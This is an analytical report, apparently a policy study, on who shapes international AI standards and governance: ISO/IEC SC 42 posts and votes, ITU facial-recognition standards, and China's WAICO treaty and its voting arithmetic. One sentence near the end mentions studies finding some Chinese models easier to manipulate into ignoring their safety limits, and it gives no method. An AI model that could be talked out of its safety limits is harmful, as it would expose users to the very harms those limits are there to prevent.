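| China | 1 | 2 |
| India | 0 | 2 |
| Canada | 0 | 2 |
| France | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 1 | 1 |
| South Africa | 1 | 0 |
| Austria, Italy, Sweden, Switzerland | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **15** | **27** |

China held three of the 42 posts, and India and South Africa together held another three. South Africa's convenor helps lead the group on natural language processing, a useful subject for Africa because AI models often handle its languages poorly. But the convenor holds the post through ISO's committee on language and terminology. None of the 27 editors was from Africa or Latin America. The United States also provides SC 42's chair and secretariat.

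Despite these figures, the same meeting, held in Versailles, provides some evidence that rich countries do not decide everything. SC 42 agreed there to hold ballots on six new projects. The proposed editors of three were Indian, and those of the others were Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The United States objected to the Chinese-led project and to all three Indian ones. Britain objected to four of the six, and Germany to two. The committee went ahead each time, because such decisions normally need only a simple majority.

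Agreeing to hold a ballot doesn't guarantee that a project will pass. But a year later, the business plan listed the subjects of the Chinese-led proposal (descriptions of machine-learning models) and an Indian-led one (the quality of generative AI's output) among SC 42's new areas of work. India, at least, can help set this committee's agenda over the objections of richer members.

Brazil abstained on all six, perhaps for a good reason such as wanting to consult at home before the ballots. It was the only developing country recorded in the resolutions as objecting to or abstaining on anything. The African members either agreed with every decision or were absent.

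The 42 posts are an imperfect measure of influence because an expert who holds none of them can write much of a standard. A better measure would be how many of each country's proposals and comments the drafters accepted, but outsiders cannot count these because ISO keeps SC 42's working documents behind a login.

Organisations without a vote can also propose work. SC 42 gives liaison status to 25 international bodies that contribute across its programme, including UNESCO and the World Trade Organization. The OECD used this status to propose a project that SC 42 accepted. At least eight of the 25 are European, among them the European Commission and a trade union confederation, while none represents Africa or Latin America. The African Union or the African Organisation for Standardisation could apply for liaison status, and a single delegate from either might let several small countries see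 drafts early.

Africans have done better elsewhere in ISO. *Kenya champions global trade standards at ISO Assembly in Kigali* (Kipkemoi, 2025) reported that Kenya's delegation included Eddy Njoroge, a former president of ISO, and Caroline Outa, who chairs its committee on conformity assessment. That committee is working with SC 42 on a framework for schemes that check AI systems. Kenya therefore has a senior person close to the AI work, through years of involvement in standards mostly unrelated to AI.

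### The ITU and facial recognition

Every government is a full member of the ITU, so Cameroon has a voice there without having to apply to a committee. In a comparison with SC 42, the ITU said it has 194 member states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations.

Companies that pay to join the ITU can submit technical proposals in their own name, and study groups turn these into draft standards, which it calls recommendations. A technical draft can pass after a four-week comment period if nobody raises a substantive objection. A draft with policy or regulatory implications goes to governments for formal consultation, and at least 70 per cent of those that reply must agree to let the study group consider it for approval. The study group then approves it only if no government present objects. On paper, this veto gives a small state far more power than it has in SC 42.

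In December 2019, the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were shaping the ITU's standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among those submitting proposals. The newspaper warned that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy. Richard Wingfield, a lawyer at the campaign group Global Partners Digital, told the newspaper that African states tended to accept these standards because they lacked the resources to write their own.

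Africa mattered because it was a market and had few other rules. A government that adopts a surveillance standard will probably use it to choose suppliers, and the company that proposed the text may already have a product that fits. Chinese companies were selling such systems there at the time. Zimbabwe, for example, had agreed to a facial-recognition project with CloudWalk in 2018. Human rights lawyers also worried that technical specifications would make mass surveillance seem routine before legislatures had debated it.

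The companies did nothing improper by submitting proposals, which the ITU invites its members to do. Western companies often prefer to work through ISO, IEC or engineers' associations, so Chinese proposals faced less competition at the ITU. The reports showed that equal membership can give governments little influence, since African governments had the right to object to these drafts but Chinese engineers had written them. The reports did not show that any African government had bought a particular system because of an ITU recommendation.

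### How a voluntary standard gains force

ISO and IEC cannot compel anyone to follow their standards. But according to the cover of the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2023), such drafts may become standards "to which reference may be made in national regulations". A law that refers to a standard can make it compulsory, or at least the easiest way to comply.

The European Union mostly does the latter. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request, and the standards take legal effect once the Commission cites them in the EU's Official Journal. A company may comply another way, but it then has to prove that its method is good enough. The software firm in Douala with customers in Paris would probably follow the standard.

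The European committee that writes these standards, JTC 21, can adopt texts directly from SC 42. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that this could further dilute the influence of weaker European groups, because experts from around the world help write SC 42's texts. Cameroon could benefit, because it has no vote in JTC 21 but could use its vote in SC 42 to affect a text that later becomes part of European regulation.

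Europe has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, and Slovenia's standards body, SIST, published the national version in May 2026 (*Information technology*, 2026). Adoption does not make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act. JTC 21 has been drafting a separate standard for the quality management that the Act requires, and this standard concentrates on the safety and legal compliance of products.

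The International Trade Administration says Cameroon's standards agency tends to favour European standards, so ISO/IEC 42001 could still reach the country through adoption in Europe. Cameroon might then recommend or require a standard it had never commented on.

Trade law also pushes governments to follow international standards. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade binds Cameroon and most other countries. Under it, governments must base product regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. A regulation that follows them is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. If Cameroon wanted rules for imported facial recognition cameras that were stricter than an international standard, an exporting country could ask it to justify the difference.

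The agreement does allow developing countries to depart from standards that don't suit their development, financial or trade needs. It also covers only goods, not services, so it clearly applies to a medical scanner that contains AI but probably not to a chatbot sold online. Trade law therefore exerts less pressure over much of today's AI than over electrical plugs.

Standards may take effect through purchasing sooner than through legislation, because a ministry, bank or hospital can require bidders to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without any change in the law. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) found that certifiers, the bodies that accredit them and the organisations they certify were almost all in the Global North, and described uptake in Sub-Saharan Africa as minimal. A Cameroonian start-up might therefore have to pay a European auditor before it could sell to its own government.

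The AI Standards Hub makes the opposite case, that adopting international standards will help African companies compete abroad. Both effects are possible. A certificate is most useful to a company that already has foreign customers and can afford an audit, but for a small company that sells at home, it is mainly an expense.

ISO and IEC sell most of their standards and use the income to pay for their work, so a critic in Yaoundé may have to buy a standard to examine it for problems.

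### What taking part costs

The ISO/IEC Directives list travel and experts' time among the costs of making a standard, along with national bodies' spending and the dues they pay to ISO and IEC in Geneva. SC 42 holds two plenary meetings a year. Of the first fifteen, six were online and nine were in Asia, Europe and the United States. If a week's trip costs $4,000, sending one expert to both meetings costs $8,000 a year.

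The expert's time is usually a larger burden. If Cameroon followed only five of SC 42's 61 projects, and each took 30 working days a year of reading, consulting, writing comments and joining calls, the work would take 150 days a year. That is most of a full-time job for someone who understands machine learning, writes good technical English and could probably earn more in industry.

Companies often pay these costs for rich countries. The committee that prepares the US position for SC 42 includes IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and Lockheed Martin, according to INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*. Employees of these companies can do standards work as part of their jobs, and the companies benefit if the text suits their products.

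India relies more on academics and non-profit organisations, and its records show that keeping them involved is hard. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* shows that at least three experts in the group on foundational standards offered to work on particular projects and then stopped responding. Two of them came from the non-profit Wadhwani AI. Cameroon might have only one such expert, and would have none if that person stopped responding.

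Members that miss ballots can lose their vote. Missing one ballot on an enquiry draft, a final draft or a review makes a participating member an observer for a year, according to CYS, the Cypriot standards body. Missing more than a fifth of a committee's internal ballots has the same result. Working groups may then exclude the country's experts too. The rule keeps absent members from holding up the work, but it is hardest on countries with the smallest staffs. An abstention counts as a vote, so a small national body can keep its status by abstaining on drafts its staff haven't read.

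### Attempts to widen participation

ISO, IEC and the ITU have tried for years to bring in more developing countries. In 2014 and 2015, ISO let members that could not afford full membership take part in some standards work to gain experience. It has also had a series of action plans for developing countries. IEC has a programme for countries that are not full members, and the ITU's Bridging the Standardization Gap programme trains delegates and helps pay for some to attend.

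*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes dedicated funding, liaison roles and diversity mandates for standards committees. Its case is practical as well as moral, because standards that ignore the places where people use AI may work badly there. ISO reported that its president, Sung Hwan Cho, similarly called for developing countries to have a voice at a 2025 session on AI in Africa.

There is little evidence that any of this has changed who writes AI standards. Developing countries have remained about a third of SC 42's members as the committee has grown, so their number must have risen. But interest in AI rose everywhere in those years, and the membership figures cannot separate the effect of a training scheme from that of ChatGPT.

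The pandemic was a rough test of one remedy, cheaper attendance. SC 42 met only online from April 2020 to November 2022, so there were no travel costs. In October 2020 it reappointed 11 project editors, including one from India, one from China and none from Africa or Latin America. By October 2024 India and China held four of 27 editor posts, and Africa and Latin America still had none. India and China's combined share fell slightly, from 18 to 15 per cent, even though the committee had many more voting members.

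These lists omit newly appointed editors, and people may need several years of experience before they lead a project. Still, if airfares had been the main obstacle, a few African editors would probably have appeared by 2024. Finding an employer that will pay for an expert's time seems to be harder than getting airfare covered.

### Early information and national organisation

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argued that success in international standard-setting depends on more than technical skill and economic power. Companies also need to learn about proposals early and to have a national system that can combine their views into one position. Those that succeed avoid the cost of changing their products later, while their competitors have to adapt.

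Büthe and Mattli surveyed companies in the United States and Europe. They found that European countries, where a single national body usually coordinates the work, had an advantage in ISO and IEC. The United States had hundreds of competing standards organisations, which made it harder for US companies to get information and speak with one voice. The advantage was reversed in financial reporting, where the United States had one dominant standard-setter and Europe was fragmented.

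The history of ISO/IEC 42001 fits the point about early information, since the main choice was made a year before the project began. Ireland fits the point about organisation, as it holds three of SC 42's 15 convenorships, more than its size or domestic AI industry would suggest. The United States leads the world in AI but had only two of the 27 reappointed editors, and it lost on all four of its objections to new projects at Versailles.

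The American chair and secretariat are harder to reconcile with the theory, as is the fact that companies work across borders. The American committee includes Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratories and a Taiwanese research institute, so a post's nationality does not always show whose interests its holder knows best. Evidence from 42 posts in one committee can illustrate Büthe and Mattli's argument but can't really confirm it.

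India is the most encouraging case for other developing countries. Its national body tracks individual experts, asks them for contributions and puts some forward to lead projects, which is roughly the kind of organisation that Büthe and Mattli had in mind. India also has a very large software industry and many universities to recruit from.

Büthe and Mattli's theory suggests that Cameroon's single, government-led standards agency should help it, but they compared rich economies, where companies already had engineers to send and opinions about the drafts. Early information from a central agency is useful only if somebody at home has the time and knowledge to act on it. Cameroon would need to find those people before the quality of its coordination mattered much.

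## The World AI Cooperation Organization: votes and membership

To vote in SC 42, Cameroon would have to apply for membership and then answer every ballot. The treaty that Libom Li Likeng signed in Shanghai on 16 July offers Cameroon a vote in the Council of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental organisation. Each member state will have one vote, so Cameroon's will formally count as much as China's. But Cameroon must ratify the treaty before it can vote, and the Council will have much less power over AI rules than the organisation's name suggests.

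### From proposal to treaty

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation in a speech at the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. President Xi promoted the plan at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). By 17 June 2026, Beijing was speeding up its preparations, CGTN (2026) reported from a government press conference.

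Representatives of 29 countries signed the treaty a month later at a ceremony attended by the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, describes it as a project that China alone devised and has so far carried out. If that is right, Cameroon gained a vote by signing but had little or no part in drafting the text.

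Eight more countries signed two weeks later: Dominica on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while diplomats posted to China signed for the other six, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress voted to ratify the treaty on 6 November (Xinhua's *Roundup*, 2026). Three days later, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify it and that 38 countries had become founding members, but he did not name the 38th (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). The term "founding member" is a little premature for the countries that have signed but not ratified.

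### Who signed and who stayed out

The other 37 appear in an annex to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. SESEC is a European project that follows standardisation in China. The table sorts SESEC's list by the UN's regional groups, which moves Russia from Asia to Eastern Europe.

| UN regional group | Countries in the group | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July | Total |
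|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 54 | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 15 |
| Eastern European | 23 | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia | 4 |
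| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 |
| Western European and Others | 29 | None | None | 0 |

The United States, Canada, Britain, Japan, South Korea and every member of the European Union are missing from the list. Many developing countries are missing too, including India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt, Nigeria and Rwanda. Thailand is also absent, although its prime minister spoke at the conference's opening ceremony. One of the absent countries may be the unnamed 38th.

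Any state may apply to join WAICO, so these absences point to a lack of interest more clearly than the absence of African signatures from the Council of Europe's AI treaty does. Magliveras suggests that some Western states will never want to join, if only because they already have their own binding rules. The two systems are compatible in principle, though, and Georgia has signed both treaties, the Council of Europe's nearly two years before WAICO's.

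WAICO's signatories include governments that had little part in earlier initiatives. Only six African countries belonged to any of the seven initiatives the UN panel examined in 2024, so at least seven of WAICO's 13 African signatories belonged to none. None of the five African countries on the earlier public list of SC 42's voting members has signed, so WAICO seems to have attracted different African governments from those that sought votes on ISO and IEC standards.

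The organization is less representative of the Global South as a whole. Cai and Guan gave four examples of countries that want control over their own technology and rules. Of those four, only Brazil has signed. No Pacific island state has signed.

SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries have nearly half the world's population. The share is closer to 40 per cent by ordinary population figures, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of the group's people. Votes don't depend on population, so Dominica, with fewer than 100,000 people, will have the same vote as China.

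### The published treaty text

The charter's text is now public. After the 2025 proposal, its details were "still under wraps", as Outlook Business wrote at the time. On 17 July 2026, the day after the signing, the RCC, a group of communications authorities from former Soviet states, summarised the treaty's aims in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Russia published its order approving the signature on its official legal portal the same day, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Кабмин одобрил подписание соглашения о создании всемирной организации по ИИ* (2026). By September, the text had been published in Russia, according to Sytnik's *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026) in the newspaper Kommersant. Magliveras goes through it by article number, and SESEC links to a copy on the Digital Watch website.

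Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes. Its members are to develop AI that serves people and is available to all, widen international cooperation in a fair and non-discriminatory environment, narrow the gap in access to the technology, and deal with its risks together. Article 3 turns these into functions:

- matching members' needs with what other members can supply;
- cooperating on capacity building;
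- aligning and coordinating AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
- cooperating on research and encouraging open-source development;
- promoting global AI governance and convergence with the UN's own process;
- working with other international organisations.

Article 3 also limits WAICO to civilian AI, so its Council has no mandate to discuss autonomous weapons. Police work is normally civilian, however, so the facial-recognition systems that Chinese companies have sold in Africa would presumably fall within WAICO's remit.

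The organisation has a Council and a Secretariat. The Council, where every member has a vote, makes the decisions and elects a chairperson at its annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". It may set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies. It may also admit outside states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, so the African Union could attend without joining. The Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions from Shanghai. SESEC reported that WAICO had not yet settled its leadership.

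Article 10 opens membership to all states and sets no criteria, but the Council must approve each application. If the Council uses its ordinary voting rule for this, one hostile member will not be able to keep a country out, whereas a single party to the Council of Europe's treaty can. Article 17 lets a member leave with at least a year's written notice, but the member still owes any contributions due, so it must pay for another year after giving notice.

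### Counting two-thirds

Under Article 7, the Council can make decisions only when at least two-thirds of all members are present. It must first seek consensus. If it has not reached consensus "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes if two-thirds of the members present and voting support it.

If all 38 countries ratify the treaty and vote, a proposal needs 26 votes to reach a two-thirds majority, and 13 votes against it are enough to block it. Both numbers fall if fewer countries attend.

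| Members voting | Votes needed to pass | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 38, all the reported founding members | 26 | 13 |
| 37, if one is absent | 25 | 13 |
| 29, the number that signed on 16 July | 20 | 10 |
| 26, the smallest quorum for 38 members | 18 | 9 |
| 3, the minimum for the treaty to enter into force | 2 | 2 |

Ten African countries signed on 16 July. Togo, Sudan and Tanzania brought the African total to 13, just enough to block a proposal in a full vote, since the other 25 members, including China, would be one vote short of passing it. African members could therefore stop the Council from endorsing a guideline that none of them wanted, such as one on facial recognition.

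That block is fragile. If one African delegation missed the session, 37 members would vote and 25 votes would pass the guideline, so the remaining 12 African members would be one vote short of blocking it. The African members would also need to agree with one another, and Algeria, Ethiopia, Kenya and Cameroon have no obvious common position on surveillance or most other AI issues. A few allies from other regions would make the block safer.

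Passing a proposal is harder, because the 13 would need another 13 votes if every member took part. A proposal to make AI suppliers test their products in African languages, for example, could fail even if a dozen other members supported it.

The number of votes needed depends on what "present and voting" means. In the UN General Assembly, the phrase covers only members that vote for or against, not those that abstain. If WAICO's Council does the same, 13 African votes could carry a proposal against six opponents when every other member present abstains, because 13 of 19 is 68 per cent. Such abstentions are quite likely on subjects that matter only to some members. The African group could then pass its own proposal without the support of most members, and a group led by China could do the same.

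Magliveras gets two of these sums slightly wrong. With 29 members, the quorum is 20, and a decision would then take 14 votes, not the 13 Magliveras gives, because 13 of 20 is only 65 per cent. Magliveras also warns that if WAICO had only three members and two attended, one of them could decide alone, but that could happen only if the other abstained. The broader concern about a very small Council is sound.

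Formal votes may be rare. In bodies that work by consensus, the negotiation usually takes place before the meeting, and a delegation that raises no objection counts as agreeing. A well-prepared Cameroonian official could get a paragraph changed this way without 12 allies, but one who first saw the draft on the morning of the meeting would probably stay silent. The Council's rules of procedure will presumably settle who decides when the Council has exhausted "every effort" and may move to a vote.

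### Only members that ratify can vote

None of these sums will apply until the treaty enters into force, which under Article 15 requires only three ratifications, compared with five for the Council of Europe's treaty.

China was the first to ratify the agreement. Russian Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin then signed a decree accepting it on behalf of his government, Kazakov (2026) reported for the state broadcaster in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification. The decree was published on 18 November and instructed the Russian foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). Neither the Chinese nor the Russian announcement mentions a third country, so the treaty may still have been one ratification short in late November.

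Cameroon had not ratified by 9 November, when Guo said that China was the first country to do so. Under Cameroon's constitution, the president ratifies treaties, but parliament must first authorise those that deal with matters reserved for legislation. A treaty that commits the state to annual payments may need this authorisation. Until Cameroon ratifies, the minister's signature gives it the right to become a member but no vote.

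Slow ratification would weaken the African group more than one would expect from the totals. If only 20 countries had ratified and five of them were African, those five could not block a proposal alone, because blocking would take seven votes. The 13 signatories form a blocking minority only if nearly all of them ratify.

The countries that ratify early will also make choices for the rest. The first Council has to adopt rules of procedure and financial regulations, decide how much each member pays and elect a chairperson. If China, Russia and one other state formed that Council, any two of them could outvote the third. Changing the rules later, with 38 members, could take 26 votes. China may well wait for more members before it settles anything important, since having only three would be embarrassing for a world organisation. Magliveras expects the organisers to want all the signatories to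 ratify quickly and at about the same time, but the treaty does not guarantee this.

Cameroon can be among the first members of the World AI Cooperation Organization and help write its procedures if its government acts within months and sends someone who reads draft rules carefully. It does not have this opportunity with the Council of Europe's treaty. The most useful rules to argue for would be routine ones, such as a deadline for circulating papers, translation into French and a right for any member to put an item on the agenda.

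### Contributions and the host's advantages

Members will pay annual contributions, which Article 9 bases on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The Union has ten classes and another for the least developed countries. Eight of the 13 African signatories are on the UN's list of least developed countries. Cameroon is not, so it might have to pay more than Senegal or Tanzania, but the Council may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay.

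WAICO may also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and it may earn revenue from joint projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not distort the organisation's purposes. Members can therefore refuse a gift from a company that wants to sell them something, but the rule offers less protection against the influence a large donor gains as staff come to depend on its money.

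No budget for WAICO is public. China will probably be the main funder, because it proposed the organisation, will host it and has by far the largest economy among the signatories. *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, quotes Alicia García Herrero, the chief Asia-Pacific economist at the bank Natixis. She argued that fierce competition leaves Chinese AI companies with little profit. If she is right, WAICO cannot count on large gifts from those companies and will depend even more on the Chinese state.

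The treaty does not give China extra votes in return. By contrast, votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also initiated and hosts, depend largely on members' capital, and China holds about a quarter of them, enough to block the bank's most important decisions. In WAICO, China would need 12 allies to block a proposal and 25 to pass one.

China should be able to find support more easily than Cameroon could. Between the Council's annual plenary sessions, the Secretariat will run projects and prepare papers for the next meeting. Chinese officials and experts can visit its offices whenever they like, while a small state may have one diplomat in China who also handles trade, visas and students. China can also offer members the training and other help it announced in Shanghai, and few governments would risk losing that help over the wording of a guideline.

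The staffing of the Secretariat will therefore matter about as much as the voting rule. If Chinese officials hold most of the senior posts, other members will spend the annual session reacting to Chinese drafts. Distributing posts fairly and choosing working group chairs from several regions would help. The treaty promises geographical balance for the Council's chairperson, but Magliveras does not mention a similar promise for the staff.

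### Standards and binding decisions

WAICO has no clear power to set AI standards or to bind its members to AI rules. Article 3 lets it "align and coordinate" governance rules and technical standards, which implies that other bodies write them. None of the articles that Magliveras describes requires members to implement Council decisions in their own law. Some decisions will still bind members, who must pay the contributions that the Council sets.

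Magliveras thinks WAICO could go further and adopt legally binding principles or guidelines without a new treaty, but this seems doubtful. An international organisation has only the powers its members give it, expressly or by clear implication, and the word "coordinate" is a weak basis for making binding rules. A member that objected could reasonably say it had never agreed to obey them. The members could still negotiate a separate treaty under WAICO's auspices, but each would then decide whether to ratify it.

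The guidelines that Ma Zhaoxu promised in 2025 would therefore be voluntary, like ISO/IEC 42001. They could gain force in similar ways, or if a lender made them a condition of its loans. Companies in the United States would have little reason to follow them unless they wanted to sell to governments that followed them. The Council could recommend how to test an American model, but it could not require the developer to provide it.

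Coordination could matter more in organisations that do write standards. If 30 WAICO members agreed to vote against an ISO enquiry draft on AI, the draft would need at least 90 votes in favour to pass under ISO's one-quarter limit. Each opponent must give technical reasons, but these could come from a shared paper. Such a paper would help a country with only one expert, but it would also give whoever wrote it an easy way to gain 30 votes.

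### The case for WAICO and the case against it

Supporters point out that no comparable body gives developing countries equal votes. Xi called WAICO a response to the Global South, and Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said it could become a leading institution in global AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres called it a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that Xi had launched in 2023 and said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table." Other foreign guests at the conference also welcomed it, Wu reported, but as guests of the host they were unlikely to do otherwise.

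The treaty supports part of this case, since it gives members equal votes and keeps membership open. But China is the only one of WAICO's 38 countries with leading AI companies. Guterres argued that a handful of countries or companies should not govern AI. WAICO can do little about the American companies in that handful, and it has no evident power over the Chinese ones.

Michael Caster, who heads the China programme at the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, sees WAICO as part of a Chinese effort to build parallel institutions. Caster is concerned about "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state should control its own digital space, which in practice can mean state control of information without the limits of human rights law. On this view, WAICO can convene governments, train officials and coordinate research until Chinese practice looks normal, and its members can then promote it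 in more influential organisations. WAICO would not need to replace other bodies or pass binding rules to do this. Caster thinks Serbia's membership should worry the rest of Europe.

This is a forecast, since WAICO has not produced anything yet, and Caster concedes that China's bid for leadership is so far more aspiration than impact. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would work through the same kind of shared position that could help a small country in ISO. The voting rule offers limited protection against it. A guideline that favoured state control of online information would probably not draw the 13 objections needed to block it from a membership that includes Belarus, Iran, Myanmar and Vietnam. Brazil, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa might object, but they would need nine more votes.

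Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, thinks WAICO mostly gathers into one institution the AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, and she doubts that rule-making is the right way to look at it. It may also give China a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN. Norms could spread along with Chinese models and infrastructure, whatever the Council writes. She said in August that little was known about how WAICO would work or be funded. That was too strong, given the treaty's articles on voting and finance, but the treaty leaves the funding amounts and most of the procedures open.

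Blablová's account fits the treaty better than the idea of a world AI regulator does, because most of WAICO's functions concern cooperation and supply, and only one mentions aligning rules and standards. She also says governments would have reasons to join regardless, since WAICO may offer them access to AI and China can look like a steadier partner than the United States, whose policy on foreign access to its companies' models has changed rapidly. For a government such as Cameroon's, those benefits may justify the annual fee even if the Council never votes on a rule.

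She suggests that WAICO's members could use the Council to press together for stricter testing of the Chinese models they use. Studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to manipulate into ignoring their safety limits than comparable Western ones. China would find it awkward to refuse stricter testing in an organisation that it founded to make AI safe and fair. Sytnik asks whether WAICO will turn the Global South's numerical majority into technological strength or mainly extend Chinese influence. A dispute over the safety of a Chinese model would test this fairly quickly, because China would have to decide whether to accept a demand that cost its own companies money.

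## What China offered developing countries, and the risk of new dependence

WAICO's treaty gives its members votes but no promise of money, computers or training. Xi Jinping offered some of these on 17 July, the day after the treaty was signed, in his opening speech at the World AI Conference. Chinese ministries released two action plans at the conference, and China issued a statement on it as host. If China keeps its promises, developing countries will get useful help but hardly any new power over AI rules, and they may come to depend on Chinese suppliers.

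### Xi's speech and its pledges

In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), Xi urged countries to help the Global South build capacity, narrow the gap in access to AI and "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI". He did not define the injustice. According to analysts in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026), the phrase draws on a long-standing Chinese account of the harm caused by falling behind in earlier technological revolutions.

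On that reading, the injustice is going without the technology. According to People's Daily, Libom Li Likeng asked for practical help; according to CGTN, she complained about standards. Xi's warning fits the request better than the complaint. He wanted countries to coordinate their rules and technical standards and agree on a global framework "at an early date", but he did not explain how they would decide what it contained.

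He made three pledges for the next five years.

| Pledge | Amount | Details left open |
|---|---|---|
| Places on AI training and seminar programmes | 5,000 | Length, subjects and each country's share |
| Centres for cooperation on applying AI | Six partners: ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, the Latin American and Caribbean bloc CELAC, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS | Locations, budgets and opening dates |
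| The MAZU weather-warning system | 30 countries | Which countries, and who pays to run it |

The training pledge comes to 1,000 places a year, or seven or eight for each of the roughly 130 developing countries in the Group of 77 if China divided them equally. That could help a small ministry a good deal, since one full-time expert could follow about five of SC 42's projects. But Xi did not promise courses on drafting standards, and a short seminar would not turn an official into such an expert.

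Two of the six partners already had centres. China set up one for BRICS in Shanghai in January 2025, according to *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay. One for ASEAN followed later that year, according to *China's AI Diplomacy and the Global South*, published by IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi. China has therefore delivered on earlier promises of this kind, but part of the new pledge may only expand existing work. In the Chinese text of the speech, the centres are "for" these groupings, while in the official English version China will develop them "with" the groupings. The difference may be only a translator's choice, but it matters who will run the centres.

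MAZU, a system that combines satellite data with AI forecasts to warn of dangerous weather, is the most concrete part of the offer. Its name stands for "Multi-hazard, Alert, Zero-gap and Universal" and is also the name of a sea goddess of coastal China. China donated a first version to Djibouti in July 2025 and handed over a second at the 2026 conference, according to *WAIC highlights China's practical AI solutions, growing role in Global South cooperation* (Feng and Zhang, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The new version improves the forecasts' resolution from nine kilometres to three, forecasts up to three days ahead and updates every six hours. Officials expect it to start operating by the end of 2026.

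Djibouti was not among the 29 countries that signed WAICO's treaty in July, so China does not seem to reserve this aid for members. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN secretary-general's envoy on technology, cited MAZU as the kind of project that deserves priority because it can produce results soon, according to Deng's article, which the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance republished. Better storm warnings are useful to Djibouti even if they give it no say in AI governance. But the country will probably depend on China for updates and some of the satellite data unless its own forecasters learn to maintain the system.

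China would have to set up MAZU in about six countries a year to reach 30. Bilal Habib Qazi, an analyst in Islamabad, wrote in Asia Times (2026) that China's 2025 proposals had been short on detail and that delivery over the next five years would be the real test. He credited Beijing with turning one proposal, WAICO, into a signed treaty within a year.

### Two action plans written in China

China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, and other government departments released an action plan on AI cooperation. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists the plan's eight initiatives, which cover data, computing power, open-source software, applications, training, rules and standards, safety, and ethics. The Chinese text is only about a thousand characters long and contains no budgets, numerical targets or deadlines.

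Some of its promises would matter a lot to a country like Cameroon. They include affordable computing services for developing countries, shared collections of text in many languages and support for local products based on open-source models. Each government would still have to negotiate how much computing power it received, at what price and for how long.

Under the three-sentence initiative on rules and standards, countries would build a system of AI standards together and promote work on international standards. They would also create a mechanism for coordinating standards, to make them inclusive and to let systems built to different standards work together. They would align their AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards as well.

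That last phrase also appears verbatim in the Chinese text of Xi's speech, and one of WAICO's functions has nearly the same wording. Chinese officials had probably settled the language before most of the foreign delegations arrived.

The initiative's verbs are collective, but it does not mention any foreign government, committee or voting procedure. If "building together" means that Chinese experts invite comments on their drafts, countries like Cameroon would only be consulted. If it means that Chinese and African experts prepare joint proposals for SC 42, African countries would help with the drafting, where they are weakest. According to IDSA, Xi told senior officials in April 2025 that cooperation with the Global South should include writing standards together. Joint drafting might be the most useful thing China could offer the minister, but the plan does not commit anyone to it.

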